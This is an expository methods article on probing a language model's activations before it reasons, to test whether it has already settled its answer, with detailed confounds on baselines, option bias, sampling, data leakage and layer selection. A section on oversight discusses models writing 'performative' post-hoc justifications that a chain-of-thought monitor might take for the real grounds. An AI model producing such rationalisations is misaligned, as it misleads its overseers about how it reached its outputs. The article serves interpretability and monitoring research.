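# Confounds in probing for a language model's answer before it reasons

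## What a pre-reasoning probe measures and what is inferred from it

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they state an answer. Because the answer comes last, readers naturally assume that the model reached it through these steps. Several research groups have tested this by recording the model's internal numbers just before the reasoning begins and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's eventual answer from them. The probe often predicts it well, and many papers interpret this as a sign that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. This experiment has several confounds, which are other possible explanations for the same result.

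### The state before the reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. The running total is called the token's residual stream, and the numbers inside a running model are generally called activations. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a paper about a viewer for these vectors, arranges them in a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. For Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, the grid has 34 rows, and each cell holds 2,560 numbers.

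Information moves through the grid upwards, from layer to layer, and rightwards, from earlier tokens to later ones, but never leftwards. The column of cells above the last token of the prompt is the pre-reasoning state. It cannot contain anything from the reasoning text, which comes later, so whatever a classifier finds there comes from the prompt and the layers' processing of it.

### Probes and their scores

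In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes how researchers run a trained model on a set of inputs, save the vectors from some layer, and train a second classifier, the probe, to predict a property of interest from those vectors. Belinkov points out that the resulting score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the original model and the data it was trained on.

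A probe trained on only a few hundred questions, with thousands of numbers for each, can score perfectly on those questions by memorising them. Researchers therefore hold some questions out of training, and decodability is the probe's score on those.

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model ends up answering "yes" than to a randomly chosen question that it ends up answering "no". Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. If a test set has 250 questions of each kind, there are 62,500 possible pairs, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 puts 56,250 of them in the right order. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can reach 1 even if nobody knows what threshold separates "yes" scores from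 "no" scores.

### The experiment of Cox and colleagues

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran the experiment on five instruction-tuned models, meaning models with extra training in following requests. Two belong to Google's Gemma 2 family and three to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, and they range from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. All four tasks come down to a yes or a no:

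- In Anachronisms, the model must tell whether a sentence mixes up historical periods. One example puts an iPhone on the beaches of Iwo Jima.
- In Logical Deduction, it reads clues about the order of a few objects and judges a statement such as "The black book is the leftmost."
- In Social Chemistry, it judges whether an action is appropriate ("Keeping things clean").
- In Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence is plausible ("Kylian Mbappe went in studs up").

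Each prompt contains four worked examples, then the question with its two options, marked (A) and (B) in random order, and ends with the words "Let's think step by step:". The probe reads the activations at the colon, the last token before the reasoning. The model then writes its reasoning and its answer, sampling each token with some randomness. The probe's label is the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct. Cox and colleagues convert that answer from a letter to yes or no, so that the probe learns the answer's meaning rather than the option's position. Each task has 500 training questions and 500 test questions.

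Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. For a given layer ℓ, write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activations at the colon on training question $i$, and $D_c$ for the set of training questions that the model finally answered with $c$. The researchers average the activations within each set and subtract one average from the other:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_c^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i\in D_c}\mathbf{x}_i^{(\ell)},\qquad \mathbf{w}^{(\ell)}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}}^{(\ell)}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}^{(\ell)}$$

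The difference $\mathbf{w}^{(\ell)}$ is a direction that points from the typical "no" state towards the typical "yes" state. A test question $j$ then gets as its score the cosine of the angle between its own activations and that direction:

$$s_j^{(\ell)}=\cos\left(\mathbf{x}_j^{(\ell)},\mathbf{w}^{(\ell)}\right)=\frac{\mathbf{x}_j^{(\ell)}\cdot\mathbf{w}^{(\ell)}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_j^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

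The score is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Cox and colleagues do this at every layer and report the test AUROC of the best layer, which biases the figures somewhat upwards.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports Understanding | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
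| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

Before the model has written a word, the probe puts almost every pair in the right order on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry. Its scores are a little lower on Sports Understanding (0.81 to 0.96) and lower still on Logical Deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where a probe scoring 0.69 puts nearly a third of the pairs in the wrong order. For GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scores were considerably lower on every task except Anachronisms, where they passed 0.9.

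From these results, Cox and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning, which they call a "pre-committed answer". They also base this conclusion on experiments in which they removed the reasoning text and steered the activations. They think the probe probably detects a general concept, such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", that is enough to predict the answer in context, rather than a signal for "my answer is A".

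Similar interpretations have spread quickly. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) decode whether a model will call an external tool, in some cases before the first reasoning token. They take this, together with steering results, as evidence that early decisions shape the reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tests whether a model that has seen a hint first commits to the hinted option and then writes a justification for it. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used a ready-made activation reader on a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, and found "walk" in the activations before the answer text. The activation reader's performance depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to it. It passed its positive control in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive", but in only 2 of 16 when the question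 was open.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with probes that pool activations over a growing stretch of the reasoning. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly call for recall, these probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they began near chance and improved as the text grew. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern "performative" reasoning. A linear probe limited to one token at a time stayed near chance throughout the text, so Cox and colleagues' numbers may not carry over to models of this kind.

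### Four claims that look alike

"The probe predicts the answer" can stand for at least four different claims, each stronger than the one above it:

1. The answer is decodable. A probe on the pre-reasoning state predicts the final answer on held-out questions better than chance.
2. The answer is decodable beyond the wording. The probe does better than a classifier that sees only the text of the question.
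3. The model has computed the answer. Its layers have already worked the answer out, and do not merely carry ingredients from which a probe can guess it.
4. The model is committed to the answer. The early answer determines the final one, whatever steps the model writes in between.

An answer can be decodable before a model has committed to it, as a restaurant bill illustrates. Six people have eaten steak and shared four bottles of wine, and a woman at the next table bets that they will pay more than £200. She would win that sort of bet nearly every time, even though the waiter has not added anything up yet. The order slip contains all the information she needs, but the total still depends on the addition, and it would change if the waiter found that three of the bottles belonged to another table. Her record would be just as good if he had glanced at the slip and thought "over 200" before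 doing the sum properly, or if he had fixed on a figure in advance and made up prices to fit. She can therefore learn from her bets that meals like this usually come to more than £200, but not how the waiter arrives at his totals.

The prompt determines the model's state before it reasons, so a probe of that state may be picking up clues in the prompt's wording. The only way to know how well those clues alone predict the answer is to measure it. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that may act or abstain, a text-only baseline predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.631. Probes placed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, which is not statistically better than the baseline, and the score jumped to 0.976 only at the end. Without the baseline, 0.68 could easily have been mistaken for the first sign of a decision. High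 scores need the same check. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the presence of particular reasoning steps from activations with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers that read only the text of the same passages did about as well. Both studies probed during the reasoning, but probes applied before it need the same comparison with a text-only baseline.

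Even if a probe outperformed a baseline that used only the question's wording, that would still not establish that the model already has an answer. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes a probe that had to choose the model's future answer from forty options. It was right 5.6% of the time, against 2.5% for blind guessing and 4.8% for a baseline built on answer frequencies. The effect held up in a permutation test, but partial information is enough to produce so weak a signal, and the paper says explicitly that it does not show a completed answer inside the model.

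A "lens" gives better evidence of computation than a probe and needs no labelled answers. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation and shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Zahedi and colleagues used one on 258 questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly after step-by-step reasoning. The right answer was already the top word somewhere in the prompt for 89% of simple retrieval questions, 39% of questions that chain two facts and 53% of questions with several steps in a row. A plausible wrong answer was the top word at most 5% of the time. For puzzles about the order of objects, the right answer was the top word only 7% of the time, no more often than the wrong answer. A lens cannot learn the quirks of a question set as a probe can, so I would be surprised if wording alone explained the result, at least for the retrieval questions.

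Zahedi and colleagues add that they have not shown that the model uses these early answers, and another of their experiments shows why they are cautious. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a lens can read "Texas" from the same model's activations at both the token "Dallas" and the last token of the prompt. The researchers swapped one state for another inside the activations. Swapping at the city token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of prompts, but swapping at the last token did so in at most 8%. More generally, Belinkov writes that a probe's good score shows that a property correlates with the activations, but not whether the model relies on it.

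*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines commitment by when the model's preference becomes stable, and measures it without a probe. At each token, the method takes the difference between the log-probabilities of continuing with "yes" and with "no". The model counts as committed from the first token at which this difference favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% confidence), provided the preference doesn't flip before the answer appears. In the main task, judging whether a sum is even, Qwen3-4B met this definition about 26 tokens into the response and 17 tokens before its answer. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the definition identifies a stable preference, not a cause of the answer.

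### Why the difference matters for oversight

Safety researchers hope to supervise models by reading their reasoning text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity. It depends on the text containing all the reasoning that the model needed for its output, a property that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls coverage. If a model has committed to an answer before it writes, the computation that settled the answer took place in the activations, and the text is an after-the-fact account. A monitor that reads the text may then find a plausible justification instead of the real grounds for the answer. Boppana and colleagues therefore propose monitoring activations as well.

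Even if a model has committed to its answer before it reasons, the reasoning text could be useful for some purposes. Li and colleagues argue that whether a text reflects the model's computation and whether a monitor can detect a given behaviour are separate questions that need separate evidence. But a claim of commitment counts heavily against relying on the text, while decodability alone does not. In the example of the iPhone on Iwo Jima, a probe may succeed simply because the two names clash. The model may still reach its verdict by writing down the clash and drawing the conclusion from it, in which case a monitor can read the real grounds for the answer in the text.

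## Choosing the label and working out the chance level

Before training a probe, a researcher has to decide what counts as the model's answer and work out what score the probe would get if the activations contained no information about that answer. A mistake in either step can make an answer look decodable when it isn't.

### Final answer or gold answer

Commitment concerns the answer the model gives, so the label should be the model's final answer. A probe trained on gold answers tests whether the activations contain information about the truth. The two labels differ only on the questions the model gets wrong, which are few for an accurate model. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) compares them for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, with a probe that reads activations during the reasoning. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own letter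 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time.

In Cox and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of the Anachronisms questions correctly. If the gold answers split evenly, a probe that always predicted the gold answer would have an AUROC of about 0.9 for the model's final answer. Their probe reached 0.999 before the reasoning started, so by this rough check it also predicts most of the model's mistakes.

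Some researchers keep only the questions that the model answered correctly, which makes the two labels identical. This filter also favours easy questions, where an early answer is most likely. In Han and colleagues' main experiment, on synthetic puzzles, it removed almost none of the data for Qwen3.5-4B, which was right 98.7% of the time, but about half for Llama-3.1-8B, which was right 51.1% of the time.

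### Option letter or option content

Many models favour a particular letter or position in multiple-choice questions. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about scientific papers. The system's accuracy of 84% looked unremarkable, but over 50 questions it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. A probe that always predicted D would have been right on 44% of these questions, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options.

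Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separate two causes of such a skew. They ask each question once per rotation of its K options, so that every option appears once at every letter. If the model sticks to one option, its answers land once on each letter. If it answers A every time, it has chosen a different option each time, which they call a flip. Write FL for the share of questions that flip and $g(r)$ for the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. The letter's share of all answers is then

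$$f(r)=\frac{1-\mathrm{FL}}{K}+\mathrm{FL}\cdot g(r)$$

Consider a model that chooses evenly among four options on the questions where it doesn't flip. If it flips on 20% of questions and answers A on all of those, it answers A 40% of the time overall. The total is the same if it flips on 60% of questions and answers A on half of those. Always guessing A therefore scores 40% in both cases.

Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models flip less (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. A probe that detected only uncertainty could therefore beat a constant guess by predicting "A" on the uncertain questions.

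Models differ in which answer position they prefer. On four-option questions, *SCOPE* (2025) found that the ChatGPT and LLaMA models it tested chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. Prompting a model to reason step by step does not remove the bias, according to the literature summary in *GYROval* (2026).

For models trained to reason at length, the evidence is mixed. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that changing the option order or the position of the correct answer mostly moved scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 5 percentage points. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that shuffling the options of a law school admission test had no meaningful effect on eight reasoning models. Differences in accuracy may explain part of the disagreement. If a model's answer to a question changes with the option order,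 at least one of its answers over the K orders is wrong, so a model with accuracy A can change its answer on at most K(1 − A) of the questions. At 98% accuracy with five options, that is 10%. Most of Ku's large models were about that accurate, so their answers could change on only a small share of the questions.

The usual remedy is to randomise the order of the options and convert each letter back to the option's content, as Cox and colleagues do. A model that always answers A then says "yes" on about half the questions, so a constant guess is right only about half the time. But the prompt shows which option is at A, and the pre-reasoning state can carry that information. Suppose a model picks A regardless of content on 20% of questions and answers the rest by content. A probe that detects only which option is at A can then predict the model's answer on 60% of questions, which is all of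 the 20% and half of the other 80%. To rule this out, a researcher can score the probe separately on prompts with "yes" at A and prompts with "yes" at B. The order is constant within each group, so the probe cannot use it to rank the questions.

### Greedy or sampled answers

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole reasoning text and the final answer, so the answer is predictable in principle even if the model doesn't compute it until the last line of its reasoning. Greedy decoding can also turn a slight preference into a large skew, since a model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% at the answer token will output "yes" every time.

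Sampling limits the probe's accuracy. The pre-reasoning state is the same in every run of a given prompt, so it cannot predict differences between runs. If the model answers "yes" to question $i$ in a share $p_i$ of runs, a probe's expected accuracy is at most the average of $\max(p_i, 1-p_i)$ over all questions. When half the questions get the same answer in every run and the other half split 70 to 30, the maximum is 85%.

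Cox and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the text. Their near-perfect scores on Anachronisms therefore imply that the random draws rarely changed the answer. We could infer less from the same scores under greedy decoding, which makes no random draws.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling by running the model on each question several times. Ku generated five responses per question and recorded how often all five agreed. Keeping only the unanimous questions would raise a probe's score, because it removes the questions whose answers depend on how the reasoning goes.

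### Outputs without a readable answer

Some outputs never state an answer, often because the model reaches the token limit first. Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B up to 4,096 tokens for each of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Only 670 outputs contained a final answer letter. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond, only 15 of 198 outputs contained one, which was too few to analyse.

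The difference between the two question sets suggests that dropping unfinished outputs removes the harder questions, which are also the ones where the model has the most to work out. Suppose a probe is right on 536 (80%) of the 670 finished questions. Its accuracy over all 1,000 could be between 53.6% and 86.6%, depending on the missing answers. A higher token limit narrows that range. If that isn't possible, a researcher can compare the model's direct answers on the kept and dropped questions to see how much easier the kept ones are.

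The rule that extracts the answer can also fail. In one of Han and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through options A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter. The next letter it mentioned therefore reflected the order of the list rather than a choice, and the researchers abandoned the run before training a probe.

### Metrics when one answer dominates

Besides AUROC, three metrics are common in this literature:

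- Accuracy is the share of test questions on which the probe is right.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the probe's accuracy on questions labelled "yes" and its accuracy on those labelled "no".
- Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. For "yes", F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct predictions of "yes", FP false ones and FN the "yes" questions that the probe missed.

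In *Why2Speak*, about 13% of cases call for the model to act. With 130 "yes" and 870 "no" labels among 1,000 questions, the metrics come out as follows (for AUROC, a pair with tied scores counts as half right):

| Predictor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 87% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Always "yes" | 13% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
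| Probe right on 70% of "yes" and 80% of "no" questions | 79% | 75% | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The probe is less accurate than a constant guess, although it clearly carries information. It has the highest macro-F1, but macro-F1 has no fixed chance level, since the three uninformed predictors score between 0.12 and 0.47. All three score 50% on balanced accuracy and 0.5 on AUROC, whatever the mix of labels.

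A probe trained on balanced data still needs a suitable metric, because the test data remain skewed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), positive labels made up 17% of cases on average for one model and 28% for another. The researchers trained their probes on balanced sets and still reported AUROC. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) has the opposite skew. Its probe predicts whether the model could stop reasoning without changing its answer, and most labels are positive because many reasoning texts never switch answer. The researchers oversampled the negatives in training and chose the probe's layer by average precision. The chance level of average precision is the share of positives, so a score of 0.8 is no better than chance if 80% of the test labels are positive.

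### What counts as chance

A probe should at least beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common label. For a question with K options, this baseline can be higher than 1/K, the score expected from random guessing. Han and colleagues tested whether the state at the end of an MMLU prompt predicts the position of the final answer among four options. Their probe was right 26.6% of the time, which is slightly above 25% but below the 27.6% that always choosing the most common position would have scored.

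A single majority baseline for the whole dataset can still be too low. Suppose a test covers two equally large subjects, and the model answers "yes" to 80% of the history questions and 20% of the geography questions. The answers split evenly overall, so the majority baseline is 50%. A probe that detects only the subject reaches 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8, even though it cannot distinguish between questions on the same subject. The right baseline here is the score from guessing each subject's most common answer in the probe's training data. The same applies to questions generated from templates.

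Chance is higher when the design rules out an option. Han and colleagues trained probes to predict which wrong option would appear next in the reasoning. A probe that had learned only to avoid the correct answer would choose among K − 1 options, so they set the null at 1/(K − 1). On their puzzles, this raised the null from 18.6% to 23.4%. A pre-reasoning probe needs the same correction if the researcher looks only at wrong answers, or only at questions where the model rejected a suggested option. With four options, chance is then a third. If K varies, the null is the average of 1/K over the questions. For an equal mix of four-option and six-option questions, that is 20.8%, compared with 20% if the researcher averages K first.

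### How large a lift 500 questions can establish

Even a probe with no information will score above its null on some test sets. If the null is $p_0$ and the test set has n independent questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}$, and z expresses the lift in standard errors:

$$z=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With 500 questions and a null of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. An observed lift of 4.4 points reaches the conventional threshold of z = 1.96, and one of 6.7 points reaches the stricter z = 3 that Han and colleagues use. With a null of 25%, the corresponding lifts are 3.8 and 5.8 points. At the 50% null, a probe whose true lift is 4.4 points would fall short of z = 1.96 on about half of all test sets. The true lift would have to be about 6.3 points for the probe to pass 80% of the time.

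For AUROC, the standard error of an uninformed probe depends on the numbers of positives and negatives, $n_1$ and $n_0$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}$$

For z = 1.96, a score has to reach 0.551 with 250 positives and 250 negatives, or 0.575 with 65 positives and 435 negatives. The lowest score in Cox and colleagues' table, 0.688, is well above both. Reporting only the best layer biases scores upward, but not enough to change that. If 26 layers gave independent scores, the best would average about 0.55 on pure noise, and the real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are so similar.

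A lift that misses the threshold may still be real, because the sample may be too small to detect it. At one set of positions during the reasoning, Han and colleagues' probe predicted the final answer with 22.1% accuracy against a null of 18.6%, which gave a z of 1.70 with 353 questions. On a broader set of 883 questions, accuracy was 23.2% against 18.7%. The lift was only one point larger, but z rose to 3.45.

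The formula for z treats the null as a known number. When the researcher measures a baseline on the same test questions as the probe, a paired comparison is better. McNemar's test, which Ku uses to compare option orders, counts only the questions that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. If only the probe is right on 45 of 500 questions and only the baseline is right on 25, the lift is 4 points and z is about $(45-25)/\sqrt{45+25}=2.4$.

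### Shuffling the labels

A researcher can measure the null distribution with a permutation test instead of deriving it. She shuffles the training labels among the questions, trains the probe again and scores it on the true test labels. Shuffling breaks any link between a question and its label but preserves how often each label occurs. After N shuffles, if m of the shuffled scores equal or exceed the real probe's score, the p-value is (m + 1)/(N + 1). If she selects the best layer for the real probe, she must repeat that selection for every shuffle.

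If a probe with shuffled labels scores above uniform chance, uniform chance is the wrong null. Han and colleagues used a probe to predict which non-final option DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would mention next. There were three candidates, so they expected a chance level of one third, but the probe with shuffled labels scored 42.6%. They attribute this to the model's habit of discussing options in order, which makes some letters more common as the next option. Their real probe scored 79.4%, which is 46 points above one third but only 37 above the shuffled score. They declined to count the result as evidence because it had failed a control whose rules they had set in advance.

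An ordinary shuffle mixes labels across subjects, so it would give a null of about 50% in the history and geography example. If the researcher shuffles labels only within each subject, the probe can still learn that history questions usually get a "yes", and the null rises to the correct 80%.

When labels are shuffled within groups, uneven label frequencies can raise the shuffled score only as far as the majority baseline for those groups. In a later experiment, Han and colleagues therefore would not compute any statistics if the shuffled score exceeded the majority baseline by more than 5 points. An excess that large suggests either a very noisy test or a fault in the data, such as a leak of the true labels to the probe.

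## Building and splitting the dataset so that the answer does not leak

Shuffling the labels does not expose every leak. If a question's wording gives away its answer, shuffling also breaks the link between the wording and the label, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels drops to chance and the real probe's score looks sound. Researchers have to prevent such leaks when they write the questions, divide them into training and test sets, and choose which result to report.

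### Questions that give the answer away

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, describe a leak in one of their own tasks. The task gives a model statements about invented categories, such as "All grixs are cumps", and asks whether a named individual belongs to a particular category. The model is supposed to chain the statements together, but in an early version, every question with the answer "false" asked about a category that the statements never mentioned. Checking whether the category's name appeared was enough to answer all 800 questions correctly. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8% on that version. It scored 73.6% on the corrected version, where the false questions also use categories from the statements and guessing would score 50%.

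Kean and Boix-Adsera tested the model's behaviour on this task and did not train probes on it. On the early version, a probe that detected only whether the category's name had appeared would have predicted Qwen's answer 99.8% of the time, even if the model had worked out every answer step by step in its reasoning text.

Researchers have found leaks of this kind before. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. separately trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. These classifiers clearly beat the majority baseline on several popular datasets, which showed that the hypotheses alone contained information about the correct label. One reason was that the people who wrote the hypotheses often produced a contradiction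 by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never". In 2024, Balepur et al. found that language models can often answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, looks for items that can be answered from the options alone by having three strong language models answer without the question and taking a majority vote. It also checks how the models succeed, because a model can sometimes answer from the options without exploiting a flaw, for example by guessing what the question was. This distinction matters less for probing, because a probe can pick up either kind of clue.

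A dataset can also leak the answer if questions with different answers come from different sources. In *Why2Speak*, the cases where the model should act came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of the others came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could tell them apart by the kind of conversation. When the researchers compared cases within one kind of scenario at a time, the probe's score before the reasoning fell close to the text-only baseline.

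The label can influence which text the probe reads. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. To hide the answer from the probe on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Kirin cut each solution at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. But the label depended on the same number, so the position of the cut carried information about the label. On a logic task, 871 of 1,557 answers stated the correct conclusion before the cut. A probe at the last prompt token avoids both problems because it reads no generated text.

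### Related questions on both sides of the split

Held-out questions are meant to be new to the probe, but a question is hardly new if the training set contains a close relative. Here is an invented example. A dataset has 500 yes/no questions, made from 50 short stories in ten versions each, which differ only in the characters' names. For 25 of the stories, the model answers "yes" to nine of the ten versions, and for the other 25 it answers "no" to nine of the ten. One probe has simply memorised the most common answer to each story in its training set, and guesses when it meets a new story. Another detects a signal that works equally well on every story and is right 75% of the time. Their expected accuracies are:

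| Probe | Random split of questions | Split by story |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises stories | 90% | 50% |
| Detects a general signal | 75% | 75% |

If 400 randomly chosen questions go into training, the training set contains about eight versions of each story, so the probe can identify practically every story in the test set. A researcher who used this random split would prefer the probe that has learned nothing about new stories. Using a linear probe does not prevent this, because it can usually still memorise the answers to 50 stories.

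Splitting by story also shows that the dataset has fewer independent questions than it seems to. If the memorising probe makes one guess per new story, it gets either 90% or 10% of that story's versions right. Its accuracy on ten new stories then has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, whereas the formula for 100 independent questions would give 5. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole stories, not single questions. Using cross-validation to test every story once lowers the standard error to about 6 points.

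Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, compared the two kinds of split on ScientistQA, which has several questions about each person. They trained a small neural network on a Llama model's activations to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.73 or 0.765 (the paper gives both figures) when all questions about a person stayed on the same side of the split, and 0.904 with a random split. The evaluation also differed, because they used five-fold cross-validation for the grouped split and single held-out sets for the random one. But their own detection method, which measures how the model's preference changes when they remove a keyword, gained less than 0.01 from the same two changes. Most of the network's gain therefore probably came from recognising people.

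Pre-reasoning probes are especially vulnerable to leakage if a researcher samples several answers per question. All runs of a prompt share the same pre-reasoning state, so a random split of the runs puts exact copies of training vectors into the test set. Leakage also affects probes that read the reasoning, even though those vectors differ from run to run. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports one difference that was 0.085 when the data was split by reasoning text and 0.037 when it was split by problem. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) avoids the problem by using one sample per task.

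Duplicates are sometimes easier to find in the activations than in the text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe scored close to 1.0 in a control designed to be uninformative. Short or formulaic responses had produced nearly identical averaged activations, which cross-validation had scattered across training and test folds. Keeping each cluster of near-duplicates in one fold solved the problem.

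Keeping related items on the same side of a split prevents leakage only if the items are grouped correctly. In Kirin's dataset, identifiers built from row numbers were repeated across maths subjects, so 195 items crossed a split that should have kept related items together. Without those items, a probe's accuracy in picking the best of several candidate answers fell from 0.669 to 0.627. A change in how Kirin scored ties explains less than 0.01 of the drop.

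The size of the effect varies a lot. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem together changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 for each of five models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) measures how much of the variance in a target quantity a probe explains. Across 240 combinations of model and random process, the median was 0.986 when test positions lay between training positions and 0.970 when the two sets came from separate stretches of the sequence. But for one process in Qwen3.5-9B, the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.64. A high median can hide such a drop, so I would report both splits for each result.

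Leakage can also push a score down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) used a dataset with two versions of each example, one in which the passage contradicts what the model has learned and one in which it doesn't. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other, with the opposite label, in the test set. A probe that judged by similarity would choose the wrong label. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected by chance, but it was 56% when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split.

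Many datasets contain examples that are related at several levels. The one behind *Why2Speak* contains about 173,000 decision points from roughly 16,000 conversations, which come from 11,498 scenarios. Splitting it by conversation could put two versions of a scenario on opposite sides, so it has to be split by scenario. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, split their data at a higher level, by type of scenario. They sorted their story templates into eight types, trained probes on seven and tested them on the eighth. They also trained separate probes for Chinese and English so that a translation of a test question could not appear in training.

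### Choosing the layer on the test set

Even with a clean split, the test set leaks if the researcher uses it to choose which layer or token position to report. How much this inflates the score depends on how many layers and positions the researcher compares and how many questions are in the test set.

For probes that have no information, the expected best AUROC among k independent scores is roughly

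$$0.5+e_k\cdot\mathrm{SE}_0,$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_0$ is the standard error of an uninformed probe and $e_k$ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 2.0 for 26 draws and 2.8 for 260. With equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, this gives:

| Test questions | One layer | Best of 26 layers | Best of 26 layers at 10 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
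| 500 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

These estimates are high for real layers, because real layers are not independent. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that taking the best of 12 layers inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The inflation was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on test data. Layer selection is therefore a bigger threat to small effects, and to claims about where an answer first appears, than to an AUROC of 0.99.

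Nested cross-validation removes this bias by choosing the layer without the questions that produce the final score:

1. Divide the groups of related questions into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run a second cross-validation within the other four folds, trying every layer and every probe setting, and choose the combination with the best average.
3. Train a probe with that combination on all four folds and score it once on the fold set aside.
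4. Repeat this with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five scores.

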